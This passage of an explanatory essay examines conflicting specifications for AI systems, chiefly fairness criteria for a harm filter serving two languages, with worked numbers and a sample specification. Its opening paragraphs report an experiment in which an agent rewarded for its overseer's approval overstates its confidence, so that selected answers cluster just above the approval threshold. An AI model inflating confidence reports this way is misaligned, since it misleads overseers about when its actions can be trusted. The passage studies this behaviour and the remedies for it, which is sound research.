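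Choosing among 32 candidates without the bonus halved the average squared error of the confidence figures, compared with taking a single answer. The largest bonus raised the error by 41%, though it was still well below that of a single answer. The selected figures also clustered just above the threshold. On questions where the model's true success rate was below a threshold of 0.7, 65.8% of the selected answers had a confidence between 0.7 and 0.8, compared with 18.6% with only one candidate. Choosing candidates at random produced no such cluster. The main results held for two other open models, Gemma 2 and Yi, each with 9 billion parameters.

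This is good evidence that a model's answers vary enough for such a payoff to distort confidence. It is weaker evidence about trained agents, because the experimenters wrote the payoff into the program that selected the answers. Lovén and colleagues leave open whether training produces the same pattern and whether it occurs in much larger models. They had first asked the model to state its confidence in words, but it gave a confidence of 1 for 93% of the selected answers and 0.95 for the rest, whether or not the answers were correct.

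#### Two remedies

Lovén and colleagues propose two remedies, both of which give up full autonomy. The first is commitment, in which the developer decides in advance which tasks the agent may do alone and sends the rest to a person or a more capable system. This does not reduce helpfulness if the delegate is competent. However, the developer also needs a way to enforce honest reports, because the payoff still favours overstatement. Checking reports against results is slow, since the number of observations needed grows with the inverse square of the overstatement. Detecting an overstatement of 2 percentage points takes roughly 100 times as many observations as detecting one of 20.

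The second remedy is to have one component choose the action and another, the critic, report the confidence. The developer rewards the critic only for accuracy, so overstating confidence earns it no extra reward. This works only if the critic estimates the chance of success as accurately as the acting component does. Small errors by the critic barely affect overall calibration, but they can let through a larger share of the actions whose confidence should fall just below the threshold. Without a delegate, the system also drops every task that the overseer rejects.

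### Incomplete checklists

A specification might avoid all of these conflicts and still fail to show that a system treats groups alike. Smola and Smola prove that no finite list of comparisons can show this when the data can take infinitely many values. They call the result the Pokémon theorem, after the slogan "gotta catch 'em all", because any such list leaves out some criterion.

Suppose a company compares its filter's false positive rates in two languages at thresholds of 0.5 and 0.9. In each language, 10% of harmless requests score above 0.5 and 2% score above 0.9, so the filter passes both checks. But the 8% that score between the thresholds could all score 0.55 in one language and 0.85 in the other. If the company later moved its threshold to 0.7, the filter would block 2% of harmless requests in the first language and 10% in the second. A check at 0.7 would have found this difference,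 but could still miss differences at other thresholds.

The proof treats this geometrically. Smola and Smola represent each group's data as a point in an infinite-dimensional space, so that two points coincide only if the groups have identical distributions. The arrow from one point to the other represents the difference between the groups. Each comparison of averages corresponds to a direction in the space, and the groups pass that comparison if the arrow has no component in that direction.

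If we measure an arrow in three-dimensional space only from north to south and from east to west, an arrow that points straight up measures zero both times. A third, vertical measurement would detect it. But in a space with infinitely many dimensions, for any finite list of directions, there is a nonzero arrow at right angles to all of them. A comparison in the direction of that arrow would reveal the difference. Smola and Smola also show that, for any finite list of checks, there are two different groups that pass every one.

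Unlike the 2016 theorem, this result holds even when base rates are equal, and it does not imply that the criteria on the list conflict. A filter can pass all of them and still show other differences.

The assumption of infinitely many values matters because, if the data take only d values, a suitable set of d − 1 comparisons is enough. For example, a filter with two possible scores needs one comparison among harmless requests, since the share with the higher score determines the whole distribution. A company can also certify a limited claim, such as equal averages for every weighted sum of ten features, by checking the ten averages.

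A good checklist can leave little unchecked even when it cannot be complete. Smola and Smola prove that the comparisons that best limit the worst case are those along which the pooled data vary most. On the COMPAS data, the difference remaining after the best two comparisons was too small to measure. However, these comparisons come from a statistical analysis of the features and may not match familiar criteria such as equal error rates.

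Some remaining differences are also harmless. Requests in two languages contain different words, so a test for identical input distributions will fail for any filter, even one that gives every request the same score. Smola and Smola attribute unfairness to such differences between the groups' data, but they accept that whether a particular difference matters depends on the application. A company choosing a filter can learn more from the theorem about scores and decisions than about inputs.

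Removing group differences from the data is not a complete remedy either. Developers sometimes train a system to produce features that have the same distribution in every group, both overall and separately among positive and negative instances. Smola and Smola prove that, when base rates differ, such features carry no information about the outcome. Their bound for yes-or-no decisions gives the minimum inequality a filter must allow, measured as the gap between groups in the share of requests blocked plus the larger of the gaps in the two error rates. This minimum is the difference in base rates multiplied by the difference between the filter's true and false positive rates. If base rates differ by 30 percentage points and a filter blocks 90% of harmful requests and 10% of harmless ones, the two gaps must add up to at least 24 points.

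### How the mechanisms differ

These results differ in how perfect prediction would affect them. In the fairness theorem, it would remove the arithmetic conflict between unequal base rates and equal average scores across groups for cases with the same outcome.

Even a system that foresaw every consequence of its actions would still have to rank the four populations, and the four principles would still produce a cyclic ranking.

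The conflict in the trilemma comes from rewarding the agent for approval that depends on its own report. The agent already knows its exact chance of success, so better knowledge would not remove that incentive. Greater competence would remove it if the agent's best action cleared the threshold on every task.

If the checklist is incomplete, the answer depends on what the company compares. A perfect filter would give like cases matching scores in every language, but the requests themselves could still differ in ways the checklist did not cover.

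A remedy for one of these problems can therefore fail to help with another, or even make it worse. Longer checklists leave fewer differences undetected, but if base rates differ, each added comparison may make it impossible for any imperfect filter to pass the whole list.

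## Writing criteria that can be met together

A company that cannot have both calibrated scores and equal error rates has to choose one or use a different criterion. Some philosophers would easily choose calibration because they think equal error rates have nothing to do with fairness. Others disagree, though not all of their examples apply equally well to a harm filter.

### The case for calibration

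*On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* (Hedden, 2021) describes a predictor that seems beyond criticism. Each person receives a coin labelled with its true chance of landing heads and is then randomly assigned to one of two rooms. The predictor uses the label as the person's risk score, predicts heads if the score is above 0.5, and ignores the room. No other method could be expected to do as well. Suppose the coins land heads exactly as often as their labels imply.

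| | First room | Second room |
|---|---|---|
| Coins | 12 at 0.75, 8 at 0.125 | 10 at 0.6, 10 at 0.4 |
| Base rate of heads | 50% | 50% |
| Average score when the coin lands heads | 0.6875 | 0.52 |
| Average score when it lands tails | 0.3125 | 0.48 |
| False positive rate | 30% | 40% |
| False negative rate | 10% | 40% |
| Positive predictive value | 75% | 60% |

The scores are calibrated in both rooms and the base rates are equal, but almost everything else differs. The predictor makes more mistakes in the second room because the coins there are closer to fair. Hedden concludes that, of eleven proposed statistical criteria, only calibration within groups could be necessary for fairness. Violating one of the others may still be evidence of a problem, such as a predictor that relies on group membership.

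In *Fairness in machine learning*, Long (2020) argues specifically against equal false positive rates. In one example, an instructor marks two sections of a course in which every paper deserves an A or a B. In the first section, 20 papers deserve an A and 10 deserve a B. In the second, 10 deserve an A and 20 deserve a B. The instructor gives 10 Bs in the first section and 20 in the second, and a fifth of the Bs in each are wrong. So 2 of the 20 papers that deserve an A in the first section get a B (10%), compared with 4 of the 10 in the second (40%).

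One of those four, whom Long calls Filbert, might complain that students in the second section were four times as likely to get the wrong grade. Long replies that Filbert has no reason to wish to be in the first section, because the instructor would have read the same paper the same way there. Long argues that nobody can complain that an inequality is unfair if it gives nobody a reason to prefer the other group.

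Long also points out that equalising false positive rates means using different thresholds for different groups, whatever the decision is. For example, if a government used COMPAS to give cash to people at high risk of rearrest, it would have to set a higher threshold for black defendants than for white ones to equalise the false positive rates.

Calibration matters on Long's account because a miscalibrated score has the same effect as an unequal threshold. If a score of 8 meant an 80% risk for white defendants but 60% for black defendants, a judge who detained everyone with an 8 would unknowingly hold the two groups to different standards.

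### Replies

In *People are not coins*, Viganò, Heitz and colleagues (2022) object that a coin's label is information about that coin alone, whereas most systems predict what a person will do from data about similar people. They consider this difference morally important, so a criterion that is unnecessary for coins may be necessary for people. Hedden had tried to cover such cases by imagining any calibrated predictor of human behaviour and then assigning the people to rooms at random. But the rooms in that version are still arbitrary groups, unlike languages and races.

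In *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias*, Lippert-Rasmussen denies that even human decisions need to be calibrated. In a hypothetical job market, 500 men and 500 women apply for a position. Because of past discrimination, 180 of the men are qualified but only 20 of the women are. A hiring committee judges 90% of qualified and 90% of unqualified applicants correctly, whatever their sex. It approves 194 men, of whom 162 are qualified (84%), and 66 women, of whom 18 are qualified (27%). An approved man is therefore much more likely to be qualified than an approved woman. Yet researchers who sent the committee identical applications under male and female names would find no bias, and Lippert-Rasmussen thinks most people would agree that there is none. The conclusion is tentative, and Lippert-Rasmussen does not claim that courts should adjust their risk scores.

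Lippert-Rasmussen also applies Long's argument to calibration. An unqualified man in this market has no reason to wish he were a woman, since his chance of being approved by mistake would still be 10%. By Long's reasoning, he has no complaint about the lack of calibration.

The two arguments reach opposite conclusions because they hold different things fixed. Long imagines the same paper in another section, which keeps the instructor's evidence the same, while Lippert-Rasmussen imagines an equally qualified applicant of the other sex, which keeps the actual qualifications the same. Someone who thinks a fair decision responds properly to the available evidence will side with Long, but someone who thinks people with equal merit should have equal chances will find the job market example more persuasive.

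Loi and Heitz (2022), in *Is calibration a fairness requirement?*, argue that the answer depends on who uses the score and whom it affects. They imagine a service that tells people how likely they are to enjoy a film. Watching a good film is worth 1 to the viewer, watching a bad one −1 and staying away 0, so viewers should watch whenever the probability exceeds 0.5. If the scores are calibrated for women but not for men, men will usually make worse choices. Equal error rates would not prevent this, because one group's mistakes might involve films they had a 40% chance of enjoying, and the other's films they had a 10% chance of enjoying.

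Loi and Heitz's other example is a judge who decides whether to release prisoners. They count only the harm to prisoners who would not have reoffended but stay in prison. If men and women who would not have reoffended are kept in prison equally often, the average harm is equal, even if the judge's classifications are less reliable for one sex. Loi and Heitz conclude that fairness requires calibration in the first example but not in this one.

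Hellman (2020), in *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness*, likewise argues that equal predictive accuracy concerns what to believe about people, whereas fairness usually concerns how to treat them. Hellman instead compares the ratio of false positives to false negatives across groups, and regards a difference as a reason to suspect unfairness, not as unfairness itself. The two-language filter would look suspect on this test because, at the common threshold, it makes one wrongful block for every missed harmful request in A, but one for every seven missed in B.

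Patty and Penn (2023), in *Algorithmic Fairness with Feedback*, connect the dispute to individual welfare. They give conditions under which equal error rates amount to freedom from envy and equal positive predictive values amount to freedom from prejudice. These results explain why both criteria have defenders, but not which one a company should prefer.

### Blocked speech and missed harm

These arguments must be adjusted before they apply to languages. Filbert's paper would have been the same in either section, but a request changes when its author translates it. If the filter performs poorly in B, someone with a harmful request has a good reason to write it in B. A bilingual user with a harmless request may also have a reason to prefer one language. The company can test Long's premise, that nobody has such a preference, by having people translate a set of requests and comparing the scores.

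If the scores match, the difference in error rates probably comes from what people ask in each language, just as it came from the coins in Hedden's rooms. If they don't match, the filter is treating the languages differently. Long accepts that people can complain about a calibrated procedure if it exposes them to more errors than necessary. Users of B could make that complaint if the company had neglected to improve the filter.

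Error rates alone cannot settle this. Hardt and colleagues construct two situations with identical statistics for outcomes, groups and scores, so no test that examines only these can distinguish them. In one, the best score uses group membership, or a close substitute such as the language someone speaks at home. In the other, it uses only a feature that directly affects the outcome, such as a borrower's wealth.

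A wrongful block resembles wrongful detention in Loi and Heitz's second example, since it harms a harmless user who had no say in the decision. The argument for equal false positive rates is strongest here, but it depends on averaging the harm over harmless requests only. If both languages had a false positive rate of 10%, the filter would wrongly block 5% of all requests in A and 8% in B, because a larger share of B's requests are harmless. Loi and Heitz acknowledge that averaging over everyone would call for a different condition.

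The argument for equal false negative rates is weaker for a chatbot. The sender of a harmful request benefits when the filter misses it, and the victim may speak another language or never have used the chatbot. Potential victims care about how much harm gets through in total. With a filter for messages between people, however, the recipient of a threat usually shares a language with the sender, so missing more threats in B would leave speakers of B less protected.

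Calibration mainly serves the company's moderators, who need to know what a score means before they act on it. Users rarely see the scores, so the film example doesn't apply to them. A company can reasonably insist on calibrated scores and still owe harmless users some protection against wrongful blocks. In *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, Narayanan (2025) recommends treating every fairness metric as a diagnostic that may reveal a problem in the wider system, never as a constraint to satisfy. On this view, the company should investigate B's high miss rate, but shouldn't simply adjust the filter until the rates match.

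### Equalising the filter's errors

At the common threshold, the two-language filter misses 10% of harmful requests in language A and 43.75% in language B.

Suppose the company wants to cut B's misses to 10% without improving the filter. It must block 360 of the 400 harmful requests in B. Blocking the high-scored requests catches 225, so it needs another 135 of the 175 harmful requests that score 0.1. It can't tell these from the harmless requests with the same score, so it has to block a random 77% (135/175) of all low-scored requests. This adds 1,215 harmless requests to the 25 it already blocks, so the filter would wrongly block 1,240 of B's 1,600 harmless requests, or 77.5%.

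To equalise both errors, the company can use the method of Hardt and colleagues, which uses a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve for each language. The curve plots the share of harmful requests blocked, y, against the share of harmless requests blocked, x. The filter has only two scores, so each curve has three corners, which correspond to blocking nothing, blocking the high scores and blocking everything.

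- Language A: (0, 0), (0.1, 0.9), (1, 1)
- Language B: (0, 0), (0.015625, 0.5625), (1, 1)

By choosing at random between the rules at two corners, the company can reach any point on the straight line between them. It can also reach any point below the curve, down to the diagonal, where it blocks at random. Equal error rates require a point the company can reach in both languages, so the best candidates lie on whichever curve is lower.

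Near the origin, A's curve is lower, and its equation is y = 9x. Further to the right, B's curve is lower, and its equation is y = 5/9 + 4x/9. They cross where

9x = 5/9 + 4x/9, so 81x = 5 + 4x and x = 5/77.

At this point, the filter in each language blocks 5/77 (about 6.5%) of harmless requests and 45/77 (about 58.4%) of harmful ones, so it misses about 41.6% of harmful requests. To reach these rates, the company would block a random 65% of the requests that score 0.9 in language A. In language B, it would block all requests that score 0.9 and a random 5% of those that score 0.1.

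| | A, common threshold | A, equal errors | B, common threshold | B, equal errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests missed | 100 | 416 | 175 | 166 |
| Harmless requests blocked | 100 | 65 | 25 | 104 |

In A, the filter lets through 316 more harmful requests but wrongly blocks 35 fewer harmless ones. In B, it catches only 9 more harmful requests and wrongly blocks 79 more harmless ones. Overall, both kinds of error become more common.

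The best way to equalise the errors depends on how bad each error is, so it is not always the crossing point. Blocking every request instead would catch the remaining 582 harmful requests in the two languages, but would also block another 2,431 harmless ones. If missing a harmful request is more than 2,431/582, or about 4.2, times as bad as blocking a harmless one, the least harmful way to equalise both errors is to block every request. If a wrongful block is more than about 4.8 times as bad as a miss, the least harmful way is to block none.

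Hardt and colleagues see it as an advantage that the worst-served group limits everyone's performance, because this gives developers a reason to improve the system for that group. But until they do, the company would be letting through harmful requests in A that it knows how to catch.

### Caps with a stated priority

A cap on each error rate in each language avoids this levelling down, and it escapes the theorem because it does not require the languages to match. But an imperfect filter may not be able to meet every cap. If the company caps both errors at 10%, the filter just meets the caps in A. In B it cannot, and the result depends on which cap has priority:

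- If the cap on wrongful blocks has priority, the filter can block at most 160 harmless requests in B. The lowest miss rate it can then reach is 40%.
- If the cap on misses has priority, the filter has to block 77.5% of harmless requests in B.

A specification that lists both caps without ranking them leaves this decision to whichever engineer sets the threshold. The people responsible should make it, and they will probably find it easier to compare these two outcomes than to say whether they value free expression above safety. Narayanan cites the political scientist Charles Lindblom, who argued in 1959 that administrators cannot usefully rank values in the abstract, and that they discover their preferences by choosing between specific policies.

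The company can give a cap priority without using the whole allowance. Raising the rate of wrongful blocks in B from 1.6% to 10% would catch 15 more harmful requests but block 135 more harmless ones. That is worthwhile only if a miss is more than nine times as bad as a wrongful block.

Caps give up equality, and the company has no further duty to improve once both languages are under the limit.

### Thresholds based on costs

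Long's alternative is to derive the threshold from the harm that each error does. Let F be the cost of a wrongful block and M the cost of a missed harmful request, and suppose that correct decisions cost nothing. If a request has probability p of being harmful, blocking it has an expected cost of (1 − p)F and allowing it has an expected cost of pM. The company should block it when

p > F/(F + M).

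The threshold is 0.5 if a miss and a wrongful block are equally bad, and 0.25 if a miss is three times as bad. The two-language filter gives only scores of 0.9 and 0.1, so the company would block the same requests at either threshold. It should block everything only if a miss is more than nine times as bad as a wrongful block, and block nothing only if a miss is less than one ninth as bad.

The formula works only if the scores are calibrated. It gives both languages the same threshold if each type of error does the same harm in both, and different thresholds are justified when the harms differ. For example, if speakers of B have few other sources of medical information, a wrongful block may harm them more, and the company should require stronger evidence before blocking their requests. Long stresses that this reason has nothing to do with base rates.

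High error rates can also change how much harm each error does. If harmless users in A are blocked so often that they stop asking legitimate questions, each further block does more harm than the first. Long accepts this as an indirect reason to care about false positive rates, and the added harm would raise the threshold in A.

F and M are hard to quantify. Narayanan describes a survey in which Megan Stevenson and Sandra Mayson asked people to choose between being the victim of a given crime and spending a given time in jail. The answers implied that detention is justified only for people who pose an extremely high risk of serious crime, and that no existing risk tool can identify them. A company could ask users similar questions about blocked requests and the harms the filter prevents. The answers would depend on whom it asked, and simply adding up the harm from errors ignores how those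 errors are distributed among groups.

This method provides no guarantee about error rates. With a common threshold, B's miss rate stays at 43.75%, because any other way of acting on the available scores would cause more harm than it prevented.

### Better data and human review

The caps conflict in B because its low bin mixes requests that better data or features could separate. The improved filter described earlier, with error rates of 10% and 2.5% in B, meets both caps in both languages.

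Improving the filter for B would also cut the miss rate in A under the equality rule, from 41.6% to 10%. B's new ROC curve is above A's everywhere between the endpoints, so the company could leave both error rates in A at 10% and match them in B.

The company spends time and money with no certainty of success. Sabadin and colleagues recommend that funders pay for native speakers to create datasets on scams, coercion and grooming, since such datasets hardly exist outside a few languages. However, their tests showed that training data in a language does not guarantee good performance in it.

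Until the filter improves, the company can send some requests to people. Suppose a reviewer always decides correctly, at a cost of R per request. Review is then the best option when R is less than both the expected cost of blocking and the expected cost of allowing:

R/M < p < 1 − R/F.

If the company assigns a loss of 1 to a wrongful block, 5 to a miss and 0.2 to a review, it should review requests with scores between 0.04 and 0.8. It would block the requests that score 0.9 and review those that score 0.1. If it assigned a loss of 0.6 to a review, it would allow the requests that score 0.1.

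In B, reviewing all 1,750 low-scored requests would find the 175 harmful ones. Even to cut the miss rate to 10%, reviewers would have to read 1,350 of them, chosen at random. The 1,215 users in that sample whose requests were harmless would lose some privacy and face a delay instead of a block. A delay is a much smaller harm, but still a real one for someone waiting for a chatbot's answer.

Real reviewers also make mistakes. Sabadin and colleagues want platforms to send uncertain cases in poorly served languages to reviewers who speak them. The reviewers also need some freedom to use their judgment, because a reviewer who has to apply the same rigid rules as a filter may add little except cost. Narayanan recounts how a Facebook moderator, Viana Ferguson, saw a picture of a white family with a black child and a caption calling the child a pet. Ferguson could not persuade a manager to remove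 it, apparently because the rules did not cover a meaning that arose only from the picture and caption together.

### Calibration across overlapping groups

A score can be calibrated in each language and still mislead moderators about smaller groups. Suppose 250 of the 1,750 low-scored requests in B come from new accounts, and 100 of these are harmful. The other 1,500 come from established accounts, and 75 of them are harmful. A score of 0.1 is correct for the bin as a whole, but the harmful share is 40% for new accounts and 5% for established ones.

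Multicalibration requires a score to be calibrated, within a small tolerance, in every group on a long list. The groups may overlap, so one request can belong to language B, to new accounts, and to new accounts in language B. Unlike balance requirements, these calibration requirements never conflict with each other as groups are added. A score equal to the true share of harmful requests for each feature vector is calibrated in every group that those features define, whatever the base rates.

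A developer can calibrate a score within each listed group by correcting it repeatedly. The developer starts with any score and looks for a listed group in which the requests with some score are harmful more or less often than the score implies. The developer then changes the score of those requests to the share that were observed to be harmful, and searches again. If a correction moves a fraction s of all requests by an amount d, it lowers the mean squared error by s × d². The error cannot fall below zero, so the process must end if s and d are always at least some fixed positive minimum.

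In the example, the developer would replace 0.1 with 0.4 for new accounts and 0.05 for established ones. This lowers the mean squared error in the bin from 0.09 to 0.075. If a miss is twice as bad as a wrongful block, the blocking threshold is 1/3, so the company would now block the new accounts' requests as well. B's miss rate would fall from 43.75% to about 19% and its false positive rate would rise from 1.6% to about 11%, a far better result than blocking low-scored requests at random would give.

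However, the 150 additional wrongful blocks would all affect new accounts. Multicalibration does not balance errors, and the theorem still applies to any two listed groups with different base rates. Multicalibration also needs enough labelled requests at each score in each group, which limits how long the list of groups can usefully be.

### A specimen specification

The sample has to be large enough to test the promises. Sabadin and colleagues calculate that, for a baseline error rate of 10%, about 200 cases per language give an 80% chance of detecting an error rate 10 points higher in one language. Detecting a difference of 5 points takes about 800. These numbers apply separately to harmful and harmless requests. They also assume independent cases, so 800 variations on a few templates would not be enough.

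Finding 800 harmful requests in a random sample requires labelling about 1,600 requests in A and 4,000 in B. At a base rate of 1%, it would require 80,000.

Sabadin and colleagues also recommend reporting each error rate with a Wilson interval, a range of plausible values for the true rate that stays reliable when errors are rare. A company can require the top of this range to be below the cap, so that a small or lucky sample is not enough to pass.

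The following specification is for the two-language filter.

| Item | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Groups | Requests in language A and requests in language B. |
| Truth label | A request is harmful if at least two of three reviewers fluent in its language judge that a full answer would break the published policy. Reviewers do not see the score. |
| Base rates | Between 40% and 60% in A, and between 15% and 27% in B. If a rate leaves its range, the company recalibrates the scores and repeats the test. |
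| Score | In each language, the share of harmful requests at each score is within 5 percentage points of that score. |
| Decision | The filter blocks requests that score 0.5 or more, because the company considers the two errors equally bad. |
| Caps | In each language, the filter blocks at most 15% of harmless requests and misses at most 15% of harmful ones. The top of the 95% Wilson interval must not exceed the cap. |
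| Sample | Random requests from actual use, until there are at least 800 harmful and 800 harmless ones in each language. |
| Priority | If the filter cannot meet both caps, the cap on misses yields. The company then sends low-scored requests in that language to fluent reviewers and sets a date for a new test. |
| Criterion that yields | Equal error rates. The company publishes both rates for each language but does not have to equalise them. |

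Scores and decisions have separate requirements because meeting one requirement does not guarantee meeting the other. The base-rate ranges correspond to the score tolerance. Within these ranges, the odds of harm change by a factor of at most 1.5, so a score of 0.9 still means a probability of harm between 86% and 93%, as long as the requests within each class stay similar.

The filter passes a cap if it makes no more than 100 errors in 800 cases. The improved filter should pass, since it would make about 80 errors on harmful requests in each language, and about 80 on harmless requests in A and 20 in B. The original filter would fail because it would miss about 350 of 800 harmful requests in B. Under the priority rule, the company could not respond by blocking three-quarters of B's harmless users, and would have to pay for reviewers until it had a better filter.
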